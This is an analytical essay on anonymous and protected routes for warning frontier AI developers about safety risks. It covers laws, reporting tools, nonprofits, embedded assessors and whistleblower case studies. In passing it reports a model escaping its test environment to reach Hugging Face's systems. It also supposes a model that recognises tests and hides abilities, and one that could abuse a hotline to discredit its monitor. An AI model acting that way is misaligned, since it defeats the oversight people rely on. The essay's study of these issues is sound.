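California's SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and has applied since January 1, 2026. It requires large frontier developers to give certain employees a way to warn the company anonymously (California Legislature, *SB 53*). The law defines these developers by the computing power they have used to train a model and by their annual revenue, which must exceed $500 million. A company with 400 staff could have revenue above or below that threshold.

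An employee can use the process if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's other rules. A risk counts as catastrophic if it could involve more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). A model that can break into networks might do that much damage if many people misused it. The researcher does not have to prove that it would, but a belief based on one suggestive test is easy to dispute.

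The other ground may be easier to use. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a researcher could point to a test that the company promised in its framework but did not properly carry out, without having to predict a number of casualties.

The company must update anyone who reports every month on its investigation and response, which is possible only if the channel can carry replies to an anonymous sender. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) adds that companies must send their officers and directors quarterly summaries of reports and responses. Companies must also give staff a written notice of their rights each year and ask them to acknowledge it. The notice is useful because, as AIWI points out, many employees learn too late that a reporting system exists.

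The quarterly summary would probably reach the eight executives, but perhaps not before the release. A quarter lasts about 13 weeks, so if the researcher's warning arrives at a random point in the cycle, there is only a 38% chance that the next summary is due within the five weeks before release. A sensible company would forward the warning sooner, but the quarterly rule does not require it to.

The summary also goes to people the researcher fears. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, the company does not have to share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing. The researcher accuses nobody, so this exception would not apply. Even if it did, withholding the advice from officers and directors would defeat its purpose, which is to persuade them.

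Critics object most to the limits on who can use the law. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. The final version covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes a safety researcher but might exclude an engineer who happened to see the network test.

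This restriction can also weaken anonymity. Suppose 30 people saw a test, but only 12 of them have jobs that qualify them to use the channel. Any warning sent through it about the test must then have come from one of those 12, rather than any of the 30. A company can avoid this by opening the channel to all its staff and contractors, as OpenAI does.

### The EU's reporting tool

The European Union (EU) has set up a channel that bypasses the developers. Its AI Office, which enforces the AI Act for general-purpose models, receives reports through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Anyone with a professional connection to a developer of these models can write in any EU language and attach documents. They can then follow the case and answer questions anonymously through a secure inbox.

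eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* gives the timetable. The office confirms receipt within seven working days and decides within 14 whether it is competent to handle the case. It reports on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Five weeks contain 25 working days, so the researcher might have 11 left on learning that the office will look into the warning, and could hear what it did only after the release.

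The office may also have no power over the case. The AI Act exempts most research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. A warning about an unreleased model could therefore describe something dangerous that does not breach the Act, at least until release.

The tool launched before its users had specific legal protection. Until August 2, 2026, the EU's rules against retaliation did not automatically cover reports about the AI Act, and users had to rely on confidentiality. The protection took effect that day, and the Commission's AI Office and national authorities also began enforcing the Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The protection covers contractors and suppliers as well as employees, but some member states may be slow to implement it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.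 AIWI notes that it applies to people whose contracts fall under EU law, so a researcher with an ordinary Californian contract could send a report but probably could not rely on EU protection if the company then dismissed them.

An inquiry from the AI Office would carry more authority with the eight than an unsigned note. It would also reveal that someone had talked, unless the office routinely questioned every developer before major releases.

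### Proposals in the US Congress

No federal law specifically protects private-sector staff who warn about dangerous AI. Sayidali and colleagues write that federal protections for these workers generally apply to reports of specific kinds of wrongdoing, and that most state laws cover only reports of legal violations. They give the example of an employee who had foreseen that an OpenAI model could escape its test environment and reach Hugging Face's systems. It is unclear whether current law would have protected that employee for warning the government.

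Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect staff who reasonably believe they are reporting a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, whether they tell their employer or the government. It would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force later disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical rules as an amendment to the annual defence bill, but extended them to contractors. A broader draft law, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower provisions.

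None of these proposals had become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August 2026. Congress was still working on the defence bill at the start of December, and the final version may or may not include the amendment.

Sayidali and colleagues prefer the federal standard to California's because it would not require an employee to foresee a catastrophe. They add that courts have not interpreted a "substantial and specific" danger as requiring one. Such a danger may still be hard to show for AI, but the employee would only need to reasonably believe it exists.

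The proposals would help someone whom the company had already identified or who chose to sign, but their value to an anonymous adviser is less certain. Suppose the eight guess that the researcher wrote the warning and find another pretext for dismissal. To claim protection, the researcher would have to reveal that they wrote it, and probably also show that the company knew or suspected this. The company could answer that it did not know who wrote the warning because the channel was anonymous. A receipt from the channel, like the strip that NASA returns to pilots, would prove that the researcher wrote the warning but not that the company suspected it.

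### An employee, a contractor and an outsider

Suppose the company in the running example is in California and large enough to be covered by SB 53. The researcher is an employee with a safety job. A contractor helped run the network test. An outside academic has never seen the model but knows a better way to test for hidden abilities. The table shows how each set of rules would treat these three people.

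| Rules | Researcher | Contractor | Outside academic | How the eight would learn of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company policy like Anthropic's | Covered if the flawed test may breach the safety policy | Unclear in the 2025 text | Covered only as a research partner or evaluator, if at all | Through the officer who oversees the policy |
| A company policy like OpenAI's | Covered | Covered | Not covered | If Compliance passes it on |
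| SB 53 | Covered if the feared harm is large enough or the company broke the law's rules | Not covered | Not covered | In a quarterly summary |
| EU tool | Can report, but protection depends on the contract | Can report, but protection depends on the contract | Can report only with a professional connection | If the AI Office contacts the company |
| US defence-bill amendment, if it passes | Protected from retaliation | Protected from retaliation | Not covered | No new route |

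A policy like OpenAI's suits the researcher best because it accepts the warning without requiring a breach or a catastrophe, but the warning then depends on Compliance staff who work for the eight. A policy like Anthropic's could be faster if the officer who receives reports is one of the eight, because that person can change the plan. But the officer would also remember the meeting and both objectors, and so might guess who sent the warning.

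A contractor has fewer rights than an employee and is often easier to identify. If only two contractors worked on the test, an anonymous report that mentions its author's contract must have come from one of them. A contractor may also lose work because the company does not renew an agreement, which is harder to recognise as retaliation than a dismissal.

Almost none of these rules cover the academic, although the academic's advice may be just what the eight need. Anthropic accepts safety reports from users by email and keeps informal contact with outside researchers, but an ordinary email identifies its sender. An academic with nobody to fear can use email, but one who depends on the company for funding or access to its models would need an independent service.

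One easy improvement would be for the company to promise that every anonymous safety concern reaches a named decision-maker within, say, three working days, with unnecessary clues to the sender's identity removed. The policy could also require a short written response before release. The eight could still reject the advice, but they could no longer claim they hadn't received it.

### Trade secrets and unfounded reports

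Developers have good reasons to keep some warnings inside the company. OpenAI distinguishes between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets, and says its technology has implications for US national security. The researcher's evidence shows how to make a model break into a network, so publishing the prompts could help the people the warning is about.

Critics answer that companies have used confidentiality too broadly, as the "Right to Warn" letter argued in 2024. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its confidentiality clauses can restrict some public statements but leave staff free to report internally or to regulators. This still leaves a gap for safety advice, because the person best able to judge the network test may be an independent expert. A company could close much of the gap by approving a few outside experts in advance and letting staff consult them through an anonymous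 channel.

Companies also worry about unfounded reports. A laboratory game by Mechtenberg and colleagues showed that this worry has some basis, but a false safety concern requires the eight to do little more than repeat a test. OpenAI protects people who make honest mistakes, but not those who report something they know to be false or misleading. The distinction is fair but has little effect on anonymous senders, whom the company cannot punish unless it breaks its promise.

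Honest disagreement is more difficult to handle. OpenAI asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether the people who made it had good intentions, sound reasons and a meaningful debate. If so, staff are asked to accept that disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong. If every objection stopped a release, a company would never release anything. But the eight executives could debate a release for hours, meet all three conditions, and still be relying on a test that the model recognised as one.

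Industry is divided on regulation. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless amended. The bill had many other provisions, so these groups may not have objected to an anonymous channel.

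## Independent intermediaries and routes for outsiders

Developers' own channels offer the outside academic almost nothing, and they require the researcher to trust staff who work for the eight executives. A third-party intermediary could help them both by receiving their advice, checking or rewriting it, and passing it on.

An intermediary can probably help most by checking warnings before passing them on. Suppose the researcher writes to a nonprofit with two specialists in model testing, who ask how often the model attempted each version of the task and what else differed between the versions. They pass on 90% of the warnings that arrive when the danger is real and 30% of those that arrive when it is not. In the earlier example with a saboteur, an unscreened warning had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, too weak to justify repeating the network test. Screening multiplies the ratio by 0.9/0.3,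 which brings it to 4.5 and raises the executives' belief that the model is hiding an ability from 5% to about 19%. However, the specialists also withhold 10% of the warnings that arrive when the danger is real.

An intermediary can also remove a date or phrase that might identify the sender, combine several reports into one, and vouch for the sender. If the specialists have confirmed that the researcher works on the model, the report doesn't have to prove it.

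But an intermediary that knows the name gives thieves, courts and dishonest employees a single place to look for it. Jennifer Gibson, a lawyer who co-founded the whistleblower-support nonprofit Psst, told the Columbia Journalism Review that whistleblowers need to act collectively, "but that requires a centralization of information". Deleting records limits the damage. If a service used by 50 people a year keeps everything, a thief who breaks in after five years finds 250 cases. If it deletes each case three weeks after closing it, the thief finds about three closed cases and any that are still open. Deletion doesn't stop an employee from copying names as they arrive.

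### Third Opinion

AIWI, the group that campaigns for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, also runs a free service called Third Opinion. It opened in late 2024 for people who work on frontier AI and cannot tell whether something they have seen is serious. About half of the insiders AIWI surveyed doubted their ability to judge this, according to *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with the group's founder, Karl Koch.

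The researcher would open a form in Tor Browser and ask a question that doesn't identify the company or reveal anything confidential, such as "If a model does better on a task when the prompts look like ordinary work, how can a tester find out whether it recognises tests?" The researcher and AIWI's staff then choose experts together, so the researcher can rule out anyone who advises the company. The staff send the question to the experts, who must promise confidentiality, and pass their answers back to the researcher. If there is time, the experts can take part in a Delphi round, in which they compare answers and may revise their own.

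The answer may reassure the researcher. If it doesn't, AIWI offers to introduce them to organisations whose lawyers can advise under legal privilege. Where the law allows, AIWI will put the experts in touch with those lawyers. It also helps people find money for legal costs.

The service runs on GlobaLeaks, open-source software for anonymous submissions, and deletes conversations 21 days after a case ends. A court could still demand anything not yet deleted, which is one reason AIWI asks people to leave out confidential and personal details. The service's security therefore depends mostly on holding little sensitive information. But leaving out details may make a question too vague to answer well, and any expert who sees a more specific question might mention it to somebody. If five experts see it and each has a 2% chance of talking, the chance of a leak is almost 10%.

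Nathan Labenz, who conducted the interview, said that security testers had tried to break into the tool and that their reports were public. He donates to AIWI and helps it raise money, so he is not a neutral source. Such tests can find faults in software but cannot show whether staff or experts will keep a secret. AIWI's description of its services does not include the number of people who have used them. That number may have been small at first, since over 90% of the insiders AIWI surveyed could not name any organisation that supports whistleblowers.

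Third Opinion sends its answers to the person who asked, not to the developers. The researcher could submit an expert's design for a better test through the company's own anonymous line, but AIWI would not deliver it. The academic could be one of the experts but cannot use the service to volunteer advice. A better method of testing for hidden abilities would then reach the company if someone inside it happened to ask.

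### An informal hotline

A single trusted person could also serve as a hotline. In 2024 a researcher who monitors AI companies offered to put potential whistleblowers in touch with people who could help, as an experiment lasting at least a month. They could reach him by ordinary email or on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. When someone asked for evidence that he could be trusted with confidential conversations, he replied that he couldn't really provide any.

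His answer was honest, and he probably could not have given a better one, because nobody can demonstrate a long record of keeping secrets without revealing some of them. Supporters can vouch for an operator's character, but his phone and email account may still contain the contact details of everyone who has written to him. An informal hotline is therefore best used for a first conversation, in which the researcher could ask for a safer way to talk without mentioning the network test.

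### Psst's store of matching disclosures

Psst's online Safe can hold reports until others match them, much as Callisto does for sexual assault. Psst tells depositors to use a personal device with no workplace software, away from their employer's network. The depositor's browser encrypts the report before sending it, and only Psst's legal team has the key. Depositors can ask to speak to a lawyer at once, or only if somebody else deposits a related report. Psst aims to arrange immediate requests within five days. After a match, the lawyers decrypt the reports and contact each depositor separately, without telling either who the other is.

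Depositors can stay anonymous even to the lawyers by giving an email address that does not identify them. Psst needs some way to reach them, partly so that legal privilege covers the conversation. It promises not to hand over deposits willingly and to fight any attempt to force it to, but it could lose.

The first version leaves the company's name and the depositor's area of work unencrypted so that the legal team can find matches. A thief who copied the database could not read the researcher's report, but the eight would know that somebody had talked if they saw an entry for "safety testing" at a company of 400, made the week after the network test. A thief who also stole the legal team's key could read everything.

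Psst's staff still did the matching themselves when Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* appeared in August 2025. Gibson told TIME about a plan to have a closed, secure language model do it instead, so that "even I don't see it unless there's a match". Psst would have to choose the model carefully, because one supplied by the researcher's own company could give a suspect system, or its developers, access to the Safe.

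A prototype from Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab would remove the single point of failure in a different way. It splits each encrypted report among independent servers, which release the pieces only when enough reports carry the same company name and subject label. A label such as "AI safety" lets reports match even if two colleagues describe the same fault in different words. But it would also match the researcher's warning with a complaint about an unrelated chatbot, and the lawyers would then open both.

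The same lab built three ways to prove that a depositor works for a company without giving a name:

- A browser extension confirms that the depositor's LinkedIn account lists a verified work email address, without collecting the name on the account.
- The depositor sends a harmless-looking message, such as a grocery list containing a hidden code, from a work account. Servers check the code and the signature that the company's mail system adds to outgoing messages.
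- A server checks that the depositor is connecting from the company's network, while the connection looks like ordinary traffic to another website.

The last method requires the researcher to use the network that Psst warns people to avoid. A copy of the grocery list probably stays in the company's mail records, where an employer who knew about the method could search for it. The LinkedIn check seems safest because it can be done without using the company's systems. All three methods prove only that the depositor works for the company, so the eight cannot learn from them whether the depositor saw the network test.

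Psst offers free initial legal consultations and has been raising money for a longer-term legal defence fund. According to its funding proposal on Manifund, a site where charitable projects seek donors, its initial audience is workers in large technology and AI companies. *Psst.org*, an entry in AIWI's directory of support organisations, lists only current and former technology industry insiders as eligible, so an academic who has never worked in the industry would not qualify. Psst's FAQ does not give the number of deposits or matches.

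Psst is designed to help people take information to regulators, Congress or journalists, who might eventually put pressure on the eight. The researcher wants one test repeated within five weeks and needs a faster and quieter route, although one of Psst's lawyers might agree to write to the company.

### A surrogate who argues the case

If the developers reject an anonymous note, nobody is there to argue for it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a dissent channel for a scenario in which the US government has taken over AGI development and runs it as a single project. Technical staff and contractors who object to a safety decision could each have a surrogate represent them in the proceedings, so that they need not appear.

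Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes channels that report a disagreement from channels that resolve it. Leaders can read a reported objection and do little about it. A resolution channel is meant to reach agreement, and Hastings-Woodhouse thinks it suits AI because the most important objections will probably be technical. The model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure for differing opinions, which includes a review panel and a right of appeal. Ideally, the three panel members would have relevant expertise and come from outside the objector's chain of command, so the project's internal auditors might be suitable.

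At the researcher's company, the surrogate could tell a panel that the network test looks too much like an exam. If a panel member asked what the other prompts looked like, the surrogate could consult the researcher and return with an answer. This arrangement offers confidentiality rather than anonymity, since the surrogate knows the researcher's name, and a detailed answer could still expose the researcher. The eight would also remember who objected at the meeting, but the surrogate could speak for both known objectors and several other colleagues at once, so that the panel would not learn who had started the case. The panel would need to decide before the release date, because otherwise the eight could win by waiting.

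Some dangers would need a faster response than a panel could give. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore suggests that any member of the technical staff should be able to halt a training run by contacting one designated person. While on duty, that person would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people, which would limit the harm a saboteur could do. The identity of an employee who stopped a run would be hard to hide, so this power would complement the surrogate rather than replace it.

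### Reporting flaws from outside

The academic has more choice when the problem is in a model the public can already use. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting flaws, which they define as conditions or behaviours that let an AI system violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Only three allowed anonymous reports. The table lists those three and FLARE-AI, the system the paper introduces.

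| Where the report goes | Which AI systems it can concern | What it can describe | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Anthropic's | Vulnerabilities | 5 |
| CERT/CC | Any | Vulnerabilities | 13 |
| AI Incident Database | Any | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | 7 |
| FLARE-AI | Any | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | 6 |

HackerOne is a company that handles security reports for other organizations. CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University, coordinates between people who find flaws and companies that can fix them. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues consulted did not know about the reporting options, especially those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

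CERT/CC can also publish a warning when a developer doesn't respond, which gives developers a reason to answer. In one case, an outsider found that attackers could easily use Retell AI's voice service to make large numbers of convincing fake calls. CERT/CC tried to coordinate with the company, which released no statement, and then published a description of the problem with advice for users and developers. It thanked the reporter by name, so this case did not test its anonymous route.

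FLARE-AI is meant to save people from reporting the same flaw to a dozen developers separately. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre launched it on July 1, 2026, as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). The academic would answer a few questions about the flaw, see only the relevant fields, and choose who should receive the report. The academic could also download the finished report without FLARE-AI storing or sending it, then deliver it through Tor. Short answers in fixed fields should also reveal less of a person's writing style than a letter would.

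A developer may still be able to trace an anonymous flaw report to the account used to find the flaw. To show that a public model behaves differently when a task looks like an exam, the academic has to run the model, and the developer may keep a record of every prompt. If the report quotes an unusual prompt exactly, the developer can search for the account that sent it. The academic could describe the kind of prompt instead, but that would make the flaw harder to reproduce.

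An alternative to anonymity is to make it safer for outsiders to sign their names. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) calls on developers to voluntarily promise legal protection to people who test their models in good faith and follow established practice for disclosing vulnerabilities. It also calls on them to promise not to close good-faith testers' accounts for running the tests. Both promises should cover any kind of flaw, including outputs that a developer's usage policy prohibits.

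Such promises offer little protection if the developer alone decides what counts as good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved this decision to their "sole discretion", and the paper treats changing that as the most important condition of legal protection. Even a strong promise would not protect an academic who feared losing a research grant or an invitation to test the next model.

None of these routes suits the academic's original advice very well, because it proposes a better way to test for hidden abilities and doesn't report a flaw in a particular model. The academic could use FLARE-AI to show that the method exposes a flaw in a public model, and developers could then apply it to models they have not released. An employee could also report a fault in a public model through FLARE-AI without revealing that an unreleased model has the same fault. But the eight might recognize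 their private network test in the report.

### Hotlines for AI agents

An AI agent might notice a problem before any person does. If the company uses another vendor's agent to run its tests, that agent could record the suspect model entering a network without permission. Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) reported on September 16 that, after a series of incidents, two new hotlines let AI agents report suspected misbehaviour by other agents.

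Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, runs his own AI contact hotline. On his LessWrong forum profile, he asks humans not to use the hotline and to message him on LessWrong instead. Greenblatt publishes two public keys for encrypting messages to him and keeps the private keys on a YubiKey, a small security device. The same public keys appear on his hotline and GitHub page. He warns senders not to trust the keys if the copies do not match, because an impostor could have substituted other keys to read the messages.

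These precautions protect a message's content on its way to Greenblatt. They don't hide the agent from the company that runs it, which may log everything the agent does. Greenblatt also can't tell from them whether an agent wrote the message on its own initiative, an agent wrote what a person told it to, or a person wrote it while pretending to be an AI. He would have to check this some other way, perhaps by asking the developers to look at their logs.

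The developers may want to hear an agent's warning, but they have good reason to stop agents from sending company information to strangers. The suspect model could also use a hotline to accuse a harmless system or to discredit the agent monitoring it. A company could prevent the leak by giving its agents an internal hotline that reaches a person directly, but the agents would then depend on the company to read the messages. The researcher could not use any of these hotlines to get advice to the eight.

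### Named assessors inside the companies

The opposite approach is to give known outsiders access to the developers' work and let them publish what they find. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

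In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations that evaluate or study AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their assessors work inside OpenAI within an agreed scope and publish independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays to publication. A delay of a few weeks would matter little for a general study of OpenAI's safeguards, but it could postpone a warning about the researcher's model until after its release. The assessors could still warn the executives privately before then.

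Assessors who work openly are more believable than an unsigned note because the eight can question them, look at their earlier work and judge how often they have been right. Assessors also risk their professional reputations if they exaggerate a danger. An assessor with access may be able to run the disputed test rather than ask the eight to trust somebody else's account of it.

In exchange, the assessors give up anonymity. The developers know who has criticised them, and although they cannot dismiss METR's staff, they may decide not to renew the arrangement. An organisation that values its access therefore has a reason to soften its criticism, like the advisers in Morris's model who want to be heard again. Public reports make such softening harder to hide, but readers cannot easily tell what an assessor left out.

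Named assessors could also provide cover for people who stay anonymous. If METR had staff at the researcher's company, the researcher could tell one of them about the flawed test. METR would know the researcher's name unless the message came through an anonymous channel, and a private meeting in the office might attract attention. But METR's staff could repeat the test as part of their ordinary work and report the result as their own. If they ran such tests before half of all releases anyway, seeing one would raise an attacker's suspicion of the researcher only from 50% to 67%, as with random inspections.

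An academic could give advice without knowing that the model exists. They could send METR an ordinary email describing a better way to test for hidden abilities, and METR's staff could try the method on an unreleased model without telling the academic which one. The staff would need permission to run the test, and the academic might never learn whether the advice made a difference.

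## Cases and surveys: what happened to people who gave warnings

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by Wikipedia and the other by the Government Accountability Project, an American nonprofit. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Beri and Baker typically spent 90 minutes to three hours on each, using interviews and press reports.

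| What happened | Cases out of 30 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The whistleblower suffered retaliation | 17 to 20 | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 8 to 11 | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 6 to 9 | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 4 to 7 | 13–23% |
| The whistleblower's career suffered | 13 to 17 | 43–57% |
| The whistleblower sought anonymity | 4 | 13% |
| The first report went outside the organisation | 15 | 50% |
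| The last report went outside the organisation | at least 25 | at least 83% |

The figures are ranges because the sources were inconclusive in some cases. Four people definitely received death threats, and three of them worked for private companies.

At least ten of the 15 people who first reported internally later reported outside their organization. Developers who want to keep warnings inside the company therefore have a reason to answer them. But the sample probably exaggerates how often people go outside, because those whose employers listened and fixed the problem rarely become well known.

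All four people who sought anonymity had it at first. Two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, later lost it, though nobody had to break encryption to identify them. Manning confided in an online acquaintance, who told the authorities. Winner printed a classified report and mailed it to a news site. Investigators found that six people had printed the report and that, of those six, only Winner had emailed the site from a work computer.

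### Why famous cases mislead

Beri and Baker think their figure of 13% understates how many whistleblowers want anonymity, because a named person makes a better news story. A difference of a few percentage points in the chance of becoming famous is enough to produce a figure like theirs. Suppose 1,000 people give warnings, 600 of them anonymously. If 5% of the named people and 0.5% of the anonymous ones become famous, a list of famous cases will contain 20 named people and three anonymous ones. Anonymous people would then make up 13% of the list, compared with 60% of everyone who gave a warning.

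The figure for retaliation has a similar problem. If 20% of the 1,000 suffer retaliation, and retaliation makes a case six times as likely to become famous, about 60% of the famous cases will include it. The bias could also go the other way. Beri and Baker's sample contains only people whose warnings succeeded, so it leaves out anyone whose employer silenced them early.

Thirty cases are also too few for a precise estimate. Even if the lists were a fair sample of all whistleblowers, 17 cases of retaliation out of 30 would be consistent with a true rate of about 39% to 73%. The study is good evidence that severe retaliation happens, including at private companies, but the researcher cannot use it to estimate how likely such retaliation is.

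AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* has the opposite bias. It describes a selection of 30 anonymous disclosures about AI companies from March 2025 to February 2026, 16 of which concerned AI safety. AIWI concludes that anonymous reporting has become far more common, but a list of only anonymous cases cannot show this.

The list is more useful for comparing what different disclosures achieved. An anonymous Meta employee leaked an internal document that allowed the company's chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and revised it. Eight people told the Financial Times that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. AIWI credits that story with prompting scrutiny from Congress, but does not report that OpenAI lengthened the tests. Meta had to respond to a document it could not plausibly disown, whereas outsiders could not easily check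 the claim about OpenAI's tests. Most of these disclosures went to journalists, so they show what publicity can do but provide little evidence about private advice.

### The OpenAI dismissals

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face, and that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. Balesni was also trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning open to monitoring. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

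METR's audit was already a sensitive subject. METR published a detailed report in late August. On September 9, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI that new reporting and research suggested the company might have limited the audit, and that the rogue operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged.

According to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), OpenAI first accused the three of handling sensitive information "outside established company procedures". A spokesperson later described a pattern of misconduct that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. An internal memo praised the researchers' work and said the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

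The three replied on October 8 with an open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies and with separate posts on X.

| Researcher | The reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
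| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it |

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by critics of the company, gives Balesni's account of the reason. Wang added that she had opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive within minutes. The researchers also denied leaking to The Information, which had reported on September 1 that OpenAI's new Astra model would be harder to monitor.

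OpenAI has not said publicly which information it accuses the researchers of mishandling. It did not directly answer questions about which policies they were accused of breaking, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which summarises reports by TechCrunch and CNBC. Bot Mutiny found no sign that anyone outside the company had examined either side's account. Korbak says OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally. In late October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers, according to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026).

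Both sides could be sincere. According to the letter, OpenAI was developing its policies on the Hugging Face investigation "in real time", so Korbak could have believed that a disclosure to METR was within his job while a security officer believed that it needed approval. Or OpenAI may have enforced an unclear rule strictly because it disliked what the researchers were saying. The public record does not show which happened.

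Earlier dismissals at OpenAI are similarly hard to interpret. In 2024 the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a memo with outside researchers for comment. *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* reports his claim that OpenAI also objected to his outside conversations about AGI becoming a government project. He said such conversations were normal at the company, and several dozen former colleagues reportedly agreed.

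In early 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed allowing sexual content in ChatGPT. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* that the company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. These cases would suggest a pattern if OpenAI dismissed outspoken safety staff more often than comparable colleagues, but nobody has published that comparison. Journalists are also more likely to report the dismissal of a known critic than of someone who never objected.

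### Whether an anonymous channel would have helped

An anonymous channel could not have replaced what Korbak and Balesni did. METR needed a contact who could explain OpenAI's systems, obtain data and answer questions with the company's authority. Balesni was negotiating with executives, who would probably not have made a commitment to an anonymous person. If Wang's account is right, her case depended on access to an email account, which no reporting channel would have changed.

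An anonymous channel might have let them raise their most contentious concerns separately from this work. But few people at OpenAI could have written a detailed message about the audit, and the company already knew which of them spoke to METR.

Other people's anonymity can even add to the danger for staff in such jobs. Suppose 20 employees know a secret that appears in the press, and the company has given two of them jobs that involve speaking to outsiders every day. If investigators think each of these two is ten times as likely to be the source as any of the other 18, they will give each of the two a 26% chance and each of the others less than 3%. It is unclear whether the leak about Astra affected the three dismissals, but the researchers thought it necessary to deny it.

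Clear written permission would probably protect such people better. OpenAI could have agreed with METR in advance on what Korbak could share, recorded any exceptions, and let an outside lawyer or board member review a proposed dismissal. These steps would also protect the company, which could show which agreed limit an employee had broken. Staff who deal with evaluators could ask for such terms before taking the job.

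An anonymous channel could have done more for the colleagues who remained. According to the letter, communications about the dismissals made them afraid to speak. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR, but in mid-November it agreed to let METR's assessors work inside the company.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's unsigned agreement

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticising it or revealing that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused so that he could criticise the company later. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, he expected to forfeit about 85% of his family's net worth, which news outlets estimated at $1.7 million to $2 million.

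He described his refusal in an online comment on May 11, and the news site Vox published an investigation on May 17. OpenAI contacted him within three hours. The next day Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He apologised for the provision and said he had not known about it. Vox later reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on it. Kokotajlo kept his shares, and OpenAI dropped the clause from its standard exit agreements. It also released former employees from the clause, except where the promise not to criticise was mutual.

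AIWI cites one estimate that more than 500 people may have signed such agreements. Any of them could in principle have revealed the terms anonymously, and because hundreds of people had received the form, it would have been hard to tell from the form who leaked it. The agreement was therefore much easier to disclose safely than the researcher's test result, which only thirty people know.

Kokotajlo's name still made a difference. A person who appears to give up most of their wealth to speak is unlikely to be doing it for fun or to help a competitor, so the sacrifice was evidence of sincerity. An anonymous writer could claim the same sacrifice but could not prove it without revealing too much. However, Kokotajlo was publicly criticising the company's terms, not trying to persuade a few executives to repeat a test. If he had been, his sacrifice would have shown that he believed the test was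 faulty, but not that he was right.

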